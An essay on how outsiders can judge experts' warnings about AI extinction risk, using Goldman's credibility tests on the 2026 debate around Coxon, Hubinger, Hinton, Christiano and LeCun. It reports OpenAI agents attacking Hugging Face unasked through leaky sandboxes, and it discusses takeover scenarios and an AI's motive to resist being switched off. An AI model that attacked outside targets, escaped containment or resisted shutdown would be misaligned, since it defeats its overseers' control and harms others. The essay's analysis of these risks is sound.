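# Who counts as a credible expert on AI risk, and are the warnings overstated?

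## The dispute and the tests an outsider can apply

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether the machines they hope to build could destroy humanity or take control away from it. The debate goes back to online forums of the 1990s, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, and until recently few people outside the field followed it. Some of the field's best-known scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have warned of catastrophe for years. Yann LeCun, an equally eminent scientist and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the fear is baseless. Members of the public can't check the scientists' reasoning for themselves or wait to see whether a catastrophe happens, so they have to decide whom to believe and how much.

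An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. A person's p(doom) is an informal term for the probability they assign to AI causing such an outcome. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Hinton's 10% to 20% is for extinction. The 25% that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave in 2025 was for things going "really, really badly", a broader and vaguer outcome.

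A warner is someone who publicly says advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe. Newspapers often call such people "doomers". A sceptic is someone who says these warnings are exaggerated, unfounded or misdirected. Neither word describes a person's enthusiasm for the technology. Amodei, for example, is a warner who believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

### September 2026

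The argument reached the general public when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on Tuesday 8 September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. In posts on X, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and of gambling with everyone's lives. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade, and that many of them say so in private but choose milder words for the press. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

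People had quit AI companies over safety before, but Coxon's resignation became news because Evan Hubinger, who had not quit, replied to it. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals match what its makers intend. Less than 90 minutes after Coxon's post, according to timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems.

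Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate" (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment at OpenAI, had long expected the technology to develop fairly gradually and safely. As he was joining OpenAI's board, he said he now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

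Hostile replies came just as quickly. Many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing by a company weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The writer Cal Newport responded the next day with *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, in which he recalled a former OpenAI engineer who had been certain in 2023 that the company was months from runaway self-improvement.

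In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He stated explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, whatever other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with Amodei.

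President Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that a conspiracy against AI pleased only China. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reported that stocks slipped that morning, since a slower build-out would mean fewer orders for chips and data centres. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, instead told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. But he said they should stop pretending that they needed permission, or that their motives were purely altruistic, given their liability if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

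The dispute continued into the autumn. A commentary from the foreign-affairs outlet GZERO Media placed it among technology panics going back to the scribes who, it said, smashed early printing presses. On 1 October LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about extinction and called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

### Four claims that get confused

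The people in this quarrel contradicted one another less squarely than the headlines suggest, because they were arguing about at least four different claims:

- AI does harm now.
- AI could cause a catastrophe.
- Human extinction from AI is likely.
- AI development should slow down.

Reporters can already check evidence for the claim about present harm. GZERO Media cited Anthropic's disclosures that Iran had used the company's AI in attacks on American ships and that China had used it to surveil Uyghurs. Warnings of catastrophe are forecasts, and they include events short of extinction that nearly everyone would survive. In September, for example, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

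Hardly any of the September warners said that extinction was *likely*. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone. Christiano expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. A probability a little above 10% leaves almost nine chances in ten that humanity survives the decade, so a listener who finds that estimate reasonable has no grounds for believing that the end is coming. Some people do go much further, such as the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the probability at 99.99%. But a sceptic who shows that doom is improbable has not answered Hubinger, who agrees that it is improbable. He objects that one chance in ten is far too high, and as Axios observed, almost nobody would accept those odds from an aircraft or a drug.

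Whether to slow down AI development depends on a good deal besides the size of the risk. Amodei worked on AI's dangers as early as 2016, yet he thinks the 2023 proposals to pause or slow development made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the delay. Trump's main argument against slowing down is that the United States leads China and would give the lead away. That argument could be sound or unsound whether or not the warners are right about the risk. Sacks said that he does not see what the labs see, but he still had a view on who should decide.

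Positions that look muddled turn out to be coherent once the claims are separated. GZERO Media accepted that the present harms are real, expected crises that would cost lives, dismissed predictions of an apocalypse, and wanted an independent international body to govern AI the way central banks guard against financial risk. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, called the unregulated race between companies a recipe for the worst outcomes, a view close to Amodei's, but objected to letting Amodei or his industry set the pace.

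News coverage blurs the claims further. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times article changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", moving the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. GZERO Media rounded his "above 10%" to about 10%. These errors are small, but anyone judging Hubinger's credibility should at least use his own wording.

Credibility on one claim does not automatically extend to the next. Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues say in private, because he was present and several current and former lab employees confirmed his account within two days. His testimony settles a fair part of the question of whether the belief is sincere, but it is much weaker evidence that the belief is true. It gives almost no support to his further suggestion that preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on improving the models, since a pretraining researcher has no special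 knowledge of how governments would enforce one.

### Two doctors and five tests

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson who cannot judge a subject directly should decide which of two rival specialists is more credible. He listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the layperson hears from them, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the specialists' interests and biases, and their track records.

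A medical case shows how the tests work. A patient has a lump in her thyroid and cannot read the scan of it. A surgeon wants to remove the lump, but an endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, wants to leave it and scan again in six months.

She can still listen to the two doctors argue. Goldman pointed out that she may learn something from this even if she can't follow the medicine. If the surgeon answers each objection while the endocrinologist keeps repeating the same point, that is a sign of who has mastered the subject. Goldman granted that it is a weak sign, because a practised speaker can look masterful about anything. The doctors are at least arguing about a lump that exists. Hubinger fears a machine that nobody has built, reached by a process that has only begun, so neither he nor LeCun can examine it. When someone pressed Coxon on how AI would end humanity, he mentioned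 a synthetic virus and a hacking spree against infrastructure, which GZERO Media rightly found vague. A warner can reply that nobody can predict the moves of a much stronger opponent. That is true of chess, but it could excuse any amount of vagueness, so an outsider will find it hard to tell whether the reply is a good argument or an evasion.

The patient could also ask more doctors. Suppose a third one sides with the surgeon. How much this should move her depends on a ratio:

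new odds that the surgeon is right = old odds × (chance the third doctor agrees if the surgeon is right ÷ chance he agrees if the surgeon is wrong)

If the third doctor studies the scan himself, and would agree with the surgeon 80% of the time when the surgeon is right and 20% of the time when the surgeon is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds that the surgeon is right by four. If he is instead the surgeon's devoted former student and would back him whatever the scan showed, both figures are 100% and his agreement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman called this kind of follower a non-discriminating reflector, and the patient learns no more from ten of them agreeing than from one.

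Zeteo collected warnings that nine AI researchers and executives, including Coxon, had made within 72 hours. Most of those it quoted work or have worked at the same three companies, and they reply to one another's posts. Their agreement is strong evidence that the fear is common in those companies. To treat it as evidence that the fear is correct, an outsider would also need to know how often such people agree when they are wrong about something like this, and nobody knows that. A count of sceptics who share a laboratory or a political circle is weaker evidence for the same reason.

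Outsiders can rely heavily on third-party appraisals in medicine. A licensing board has examined both doctors, a hospital has hired them, and the examinations are based on the recorded outcomes of thousands of earlier thyroid patients. No profession has comparable training in extinction by AI, because there are no past cases. Hinton's Nobel Prize is evidence that he did important science. Hubinger's post at Anthropic and LeCun's former one at Meta show that well-funded companies thought highly of them. These appraisals help an outsider judge whether the three men understand AI systems, but predicting how a contest between such systems and the human race would go takes more than that understanding.

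Interests are easier for a layperson to see, which may be why so much of the September argument was about them. The surgeon earns a fee if he operates. If the endocrinologist works for an insurer, her employer saves money when patients wait. Neither fact is evidence about the lump, but each is a reason to give that doctor's word less weight, and the obvious remedy is to find a doctor with nothing at stake. Such people are scarce in AI. Amodei's company is preparing to sell shares, and he wants rules that, according to cynics, would make it harder for new competitors. LeCun is building a company, AMI Labs, and Trump has an election in November. The people who see unreleased models most closely work for the firms that own them. Sacks admitted that he does not see what they see, and the same is true of nearly everyone else. An outsider who rejected all testimony from people with a stake would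 lose most of the direct knowledge available.

The remaining test is track record, which Goldman thought might be the layperson's best evidence. He argued that laypeople can check some predictions without the expertise needed to make them. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would. The thyroid patient can use a track record too, because a pathologist examines each lump the surgeon removes, so other people can count how often the surgeon has been right over the years.

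An outsider can learn little about a forecaster's accuracy from a forecast of extinction. If it comes true, nobody is left to check it, and if it doesn't, the result only slightly favours those who thought extinction less likely. Suppose an outsider starts out trusting two forecasters equally: a warner who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2036 and a sceptic who gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives to 2036, the sceptic will have given that result a probability of 99.9% and the warner 90%, so the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of 99.9 ÷ 90, or about 1.11. The outsider's trust moves from 50–50 to roughly 53–47. Ordinary forecasters can make hundreds of predictions, which lets a checker see whether the things they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time, but extinction allows only one trial.

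Survival is ambiguous for another reason. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the comparison of AI to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, a warning that people heed will look like a false alarm afterwards. Optimists point out that people mostly prevented feared disasters such as the Y2K computer bug by fixing the problems in time, and they expect this to happen again. The absence of a disaster by 2036 would therefore be consistent with both views.

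An outsider can score the smaller predictions that people make along the way. Amodei's remark about the botnet, for example, has a deadline of September 2027, although the wording "could be capable of" makes it hard to show that he was wrong.

A more general doubt about Goldman's list is that using it well takes some of the expertise it is meant to replace. The patient has to know that a thyroid surgeon's certificate is relevant and a dentist's is not, and that two doctors who trained together may not be independent. She learns this about medicine from ordinary life, but most people have not had the chance to learn the equivalent about AI, so the same kinds of evidence can mislead them more easily. The difficulty is mild for claims about present harm, because there are incidents to investigate and people who know how to investigate them. It is also manageable for the proposal to slow down,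 much of which is for economists, diplomats and voters to judge. It is worst for claims about catastrophe and extinction, where a listener has to decide which kinds of knowledge are relevant before any expert's standing can count for much.

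## The case for heeding the warnings

The argument from authority for heeding the warnings starts with the fact that several kinds of expert are worried, which a listener can notice without knowing which kind of expertise matters most. People who built the technology think it could escape human control, and so do knowledgeable people who don't work at AI companies. Nobody who knows as much can show that the danger is negligible, so, the argument goes, the public should act as though it may be real.

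The warnings can be worth heeding even if they are probably overstated. Suppose a listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the sceptics are right to put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1%, and a 20% chance that the warners are right to put it at 10%. Her own estimate should then be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2%. She would have to be almost sure that the warners are wrong for her estimate to be low enough to ignore.

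The same arithmetic is easy to abuse because the highest number dominates the average. If she gave Yampolskiy's 99.99% the same one-in-five weight, her estimate would be 20%. Her result therefore depends heavily on how much trust the people who give high estimates have earned, and on whether they reached their views independently.

### Hinton, Bengio and Christiano

Hinton left Google in 2023 after more than ten years there, saying he wanted to talk freely about AI's risks. That year he put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10%, and he raised it a year later, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the Guardian. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable, though he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026).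 He thought it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* He had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, and later in 10 to 20, but now thought it might come in ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

In the Guardian interview, published in the autumn, Hinton applied his 10% to 20% to the coming decades. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the number wasn't based on science or research. Hinton partly agreed. He said that he wasn't forecasting anything and used the number to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. Nobody, he said, would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. This makes his figure easier to defend but harder to use, since a listener shouldn't use it in a calculation as if someone had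 measured it. But Hinton sometimes treats it as more than a signal. When he calls 1% foolish, he is making a claim about the size of the risk, and someone who thinks that nobody can estimate the risk needs a reason for ruling 1% out.

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and LeCun, and turned to campaigning in 2023, according to Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He signed the three public statements of 2023 and 2025 described below. In a September 2026 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that losing control of AI could lead, at the extreme, to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", but they gave no probability.

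Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible by training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough*, Christiano wrote in a September 2026 statement that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He added that if people permanently lost control of a superintelligence, "most people could die" (full sentence in Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*).

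Christiano went further in three lectures that autumn, which *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces. He sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now and nobody could stop them. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance at "something like a coin flip". He hopes for much better because he expects them to take more care, but he thinks the risk stays exceptionally high even under realistic policies. He also said that no model or set of past cases supports a number, so any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. His estimate isn't comparable with Hinton's 10% either, because he would count a takeover even if everyone lived, though he thinks one would probably kill many people.

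Christiano's testimony has extra force because he changed his mind. A warning is uninformative if the person giving it would have done so whatever happened. In an older interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave very powerful AI only a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observed that, apart from the timing, Christiano now describes almost the same world he might have described in 2016. Alexander quotes an earlier remark in which Christiano gave even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Recent events seem to have changed his timeline much more than his view of what happens once powerful AI arrives. His shift is therefore good evidence that AI is advancing faster than a careful observer expected, but weaker evidence that fast progress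 ends in a takeover.

### What the signatories agreed to

People who warn about AI risk often cite joint statements as proof that their view is widespread, but what a signature means varies a good deal from one statement to another.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included Bengio, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, but not Hinton. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so a signature doesn't prove that the signatory feared extinction.

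Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio both signed this one, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Signing committed them to very little. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so even someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could have signed it honestly.

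The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, was far more demanding. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, along with public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The three company heads who had signed the sentence about extinction did not sign this statement.

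Company leaders signed another warning in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter open only to employees of frontier AI companies. An early copy carried 1,171 names, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not mention extinction or ask for a slowdown now, and they left open when the tools should be used. CNN's headline for Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, therefore overstated their request.

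The signatories don't agree about much beyond that. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Mowshowitz, who strongly supported the letter, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it appealed to people because they could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. That made the petition effective, but it also means the signatures don't show how many employees expect, or even seriously fear, the end of humanity. The letter is better evidence that many of them think AI research may soon speed up sharply.

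*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect such an explosion, which it defines as recursive self-improvement fast enough to compress years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The company executives signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

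Whether this happens depends heavily on a quantity they call r, the returns to research effort. Better AI adds to the automated workforce, but new ideas also get harder to find. If r is above 1, the growing workforce wins and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. On the averaged figures, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, so nine doublings take about 17 months:

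4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, provided that machines do all the research and no other bottleneck appears. Those are big assumptions. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas reach below 1, the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would slow progress is mixed, and there is no direct evidence in the paper on whether slow steps such as long training runs would. The paper acknowledges all this, and concludes that an explosion is possible, that it could be extremely dangerous, and that governments should urgently find out what is happening inside the companies, develop ways to constrain the process and prepare for its effects.

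The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest of these documents and expresses the least alarm. Bengio chaired it, more than a hundred experts helped write it, and the British government published it in February. Its contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two well-known critics of predictions of superintelligence. The group broadly agreed that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, though those abilities were improving. The report records wide disagreement about whether later systems might do so. Some experts find the idea implausible, while others think it likely enough to need preparation now. Warners can fairly say that a panel with sceptics on it did not find the danger negligible, but not that it endorsed a 10% risk or any other figure. The report came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging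 Face, so its assessment of what AI systems can do is already somewhat dated.

### How many witnesses are there?

How much weight a thousand signatures on a warning deserve depends on how independently the signatories made up their minds. Suppose a witness would raise the alarm 60% of the time if the danger were serious and 20% of the time if it weren't. Her warning multiplies the odds of serious danger by three, so a listener who began at odds of 1 to 9, a 10% chance, moves to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second witness with the same habits, who judges independently, multiplies the odds by three again, which brings the listener to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second witness only repeats the first, the listener stays at 25%.

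Real people usually fall in between. Suppose the second witness copies the first half the time and otherwise thinks for himself. He will then agree 80% of the time if the danger is serious and 60% of the time if it isn't. His agreement multiplies the odds by only 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, which brings the listener to about 31%. It takes about four such witnesses to shift the odds as much as one independent witness would.

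The warnings share a fair number of authors and signatories. Pachocki, Clark and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song signed the July letter and co-wrote the September paper. Chan and colleagues cite two earlier works for their statement that loss of control could end in extinction: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and a 2024 article in Science, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Ten of the 22 are also named as authors on one or both of those works. Hinton and Bengio are named on all three documents, so the three are not fully independent sources.

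The personal ties go back further. In 2017 Amodei said OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. Christiano's recent lectures are part of a series named after Hinton and hosted by him. The line between insiders and outsiders is also not always clear. The September paper lists only Song's university affiliation, but the July letter lists her as a vice president at Meta.

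Outsiders also get much of their evidence from insiders. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic made that measurement, and outsiders such as Bengio can't repeat it. Chan and colleagues themselves complain that much of the data governments need exists only inside the companies. If the companies have overestimated how far AI is speeding up their work, Bengio's judgement and Pachocki's could be wrong for the same reason.

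Alexander defends the warners' independence on different grounds, arguing that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those with them. He cites a survey of mostly academic researchers, as well as Hinton and Bengio. Of the three prizewinners, only LeCun runs an AI company, and he isn't worried. Alexander also points to a transcript from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest warners. The transcript is good evidence against the charge that companies invented the fear to sell their products. It is weaker evidence that the warners formed their views independently, because it places Amodei in a small circle that was already discussing the idea and whose members may have learned their fears from one another.

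The warners have a better reply: sharing evidence is different from copying. Two doctors who read the same scan separately can both be misled by a faulty scanner, but their agreement still makes it less likely that either has misread the scan. Hinton was giving a figure of about 10% three years before a BBC presenter put Hubinger's figure to him, so he can't have been repeating it. He and Bengio were also eminent scientists with decades of work in the field when they came to the subject, and had no need to take their views on neural networks from Yudkowsky or Amodei.

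We can therefore reasonably count several partly independent witnesses, far fewer than the number of signatures but enough to make the warnings hard to dismiss without an argument. Their testimony supports some requests much better than others. If the danger turns out to be small, governments will have lost little by preparing the tools that the July signatories asked for. A prohibition on superintelligence could delay medical and scientific progress by years, so its supporters need stronger evidence of a large danger than these witnesses' agreement.

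## The case that the warnings are exaggerated

Most of the prominent sceptics think AI is dangerous. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese summary of his views. Jerry Kaplan also sees real risks, as he told Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. These sceptics reject the narrower claim that AI may well wipe humanity out and that governments should plan around that possibility.

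Some of the sceptics' arguments are about what AI can do, and others are about how people talk about it. Someone could agree that the press covers AI badly and still think the risk of extinction is 10%, so it matters which kind of argument a sceptic is making.

### What the machines can't do

LeCun makes the most sweeping case. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems aren't smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He thinks that outside mathematics and software, they mostly reproduce what people already know. They learn from recorded information and don't understand the physical world well enough to predict, as a person can, what will happen next. He also expects gradual progress in many separate fields, so he rules out a machine with superhuman powers suddenly appearing.

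People who warn about AI risk agree with part of this. Hubinger, for example, rates the risk from present models as low. The dispute is about future models, and LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and software, matter a great deal there. They are the main skills an AI system needs to help design a better one, so a system could speed up AI research while remaining very bad at physical tasks such as kitchen work. LeCun's company is also trying to build machines that understand the physical world. If he succeeds, the limits of today's models will no longer be a reason for reassurance, and his case will depend on progress staying gradual and on engineers building the new systems safely.

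He is confident that they can. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. But aircraft became safe over decades, as investigators examined crashed planes and regulators grounded faulty models. That history is much less encouraging about a permanent loss of control than about accidents people can recover and learn from.

LeCun applies the same faith in engineering to the July attack on Hugging Face, and considers such incidents totally preventable. He told Forlini that OpenAI's agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes, the sealed test environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also blames OpenAI's security. In Ball (2026), *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip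 Ball reports her view that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that the engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the staff could have shut it down at any time if they had been paying attention.

LeCun's account is a good answer to anyone who thinks the agents showed mysterious new powers, but a weaker one to people who warn about AI risk, because they expect companies in a race to make such mistakes. LeCun himself says that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Ball writes that the model defied its engineers' instructions, which seems to contradict LeCun's account. But both descriptions would fit a system that pursued its assigned task by forbidden means, which is close to what alignment researchers fear.

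Sceptics also question whether a machine would want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek to dominate because evolution shaped them to compete, whereas a machine need not have that drive. Pinker makes a similar point about the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He thinks such scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser.

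People who warn about AI risk reply that a machine could be dangerous without wanting power for its own sake. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an article in The American Conservative that only partly accepts the warnings, gives the standard comparison of a construction crew that kicks over an ant hill to make room for a skyscraper without hating the ants. A system with almost any ambitious goal has some reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. That reasoning works for a machine that maximises one thing regardless of the consequences. It is unclear whether companies are building machines like that, and Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't settle the question.

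Pinker also doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising until a machine knows everything. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replied, mostly on empirical grounds, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He says the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason to expect that to happen just short of human ability. He also recalls a spoof paper from 2017 that "proved" machines can never be larger than people because an object can be big in one dimension and small in another,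 even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. But Alexander's evidence answers only half of Pinker's argument, because benchmark scores can't show how far a very clever machine would get without slow experiments in the real world.

The physician Vinay Prasad makes this point about engineered viruses, the usual weapon in extinction scenarios, in *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all*. He accepts that AI could make a virus deadlier or more contagious, but he argues that to kill everyone it would have to do both and also keep milder strains from taking over the way the Omicron variant of Covid did. He adds that a machine that solves a famous problem in mathematics won't necessarily be able to do the same in biology.

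The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, offers an answer to Prasad's objection. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes a passage in which the fictional AI releases a dozen biological weapons that silently infect almost everyone, then triggers them with a chemical spray. If a virus does no harm while it spreads, milder strains gain no advantage. But strains that lost the hidden trigger would spread just as well, and the answer depends on a weapon that nobody has shown to be possible.

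Prasad's objection also applies only to extinction. An AI system could permanently take control from people while leaving most of them alive. Prasad also thinks AI could quite possibly wreak havoc on financial systems and electrical grids.

Pinker pointed out in late November 2026 that 2027, the year the scenario gave as most likely, was about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030. The 2027 date was a guess about when AI would overtake people.

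Marcus has long argued that language models reason unreliably and that making them bigger won't produce general intelligence. His claim about extinction is fairly modest. In Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, he denied that extinction would happen by 2030, after Coxon said on television that humans might not be here in five years. Hubinger's 10% covers the years to 2036, so Marcus could be right about 2030 without Hubinger being wrong.

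### Insiders as oracles

In Prospect, Ball argued that reporters gave Coxon and Hubinger an authority that their jobs don't confer. He complained that hardly anyone asked where their claims came from, because journalists assumed that the people who make a technology know best. When Hinton backed Hubinger's figure on the BBC, the presenter's only reply was "Wow. Oh my god." When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball would have asked him whether that was all he had, since anyone could have told that story without inside knowledge.

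Ball thinks both men acted in good faith, but he blames an industry that has spent years presenting its leaders as super-smart men whose inventions most people can't understand. Journalists, he says, marvel at insiders whether they promise paradise or predict doom, and ignore critics or label them sceptics. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle" and wants many other kinds of expert to have a say. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat enthusiasts and doomers as sharing an inflated belief in the technology's power.

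Ball argues from history that AI researchers have often misunderstood minds. Those who founded the field in 1956 thought chess was a good test of human-like intelligence, and some expected machines to think like humans within a couple of decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it did so by crunching numbers, and nobody thought it was conscious. Hinton suspects that today's AI may be conscious, a view very few cognitive scientists share.

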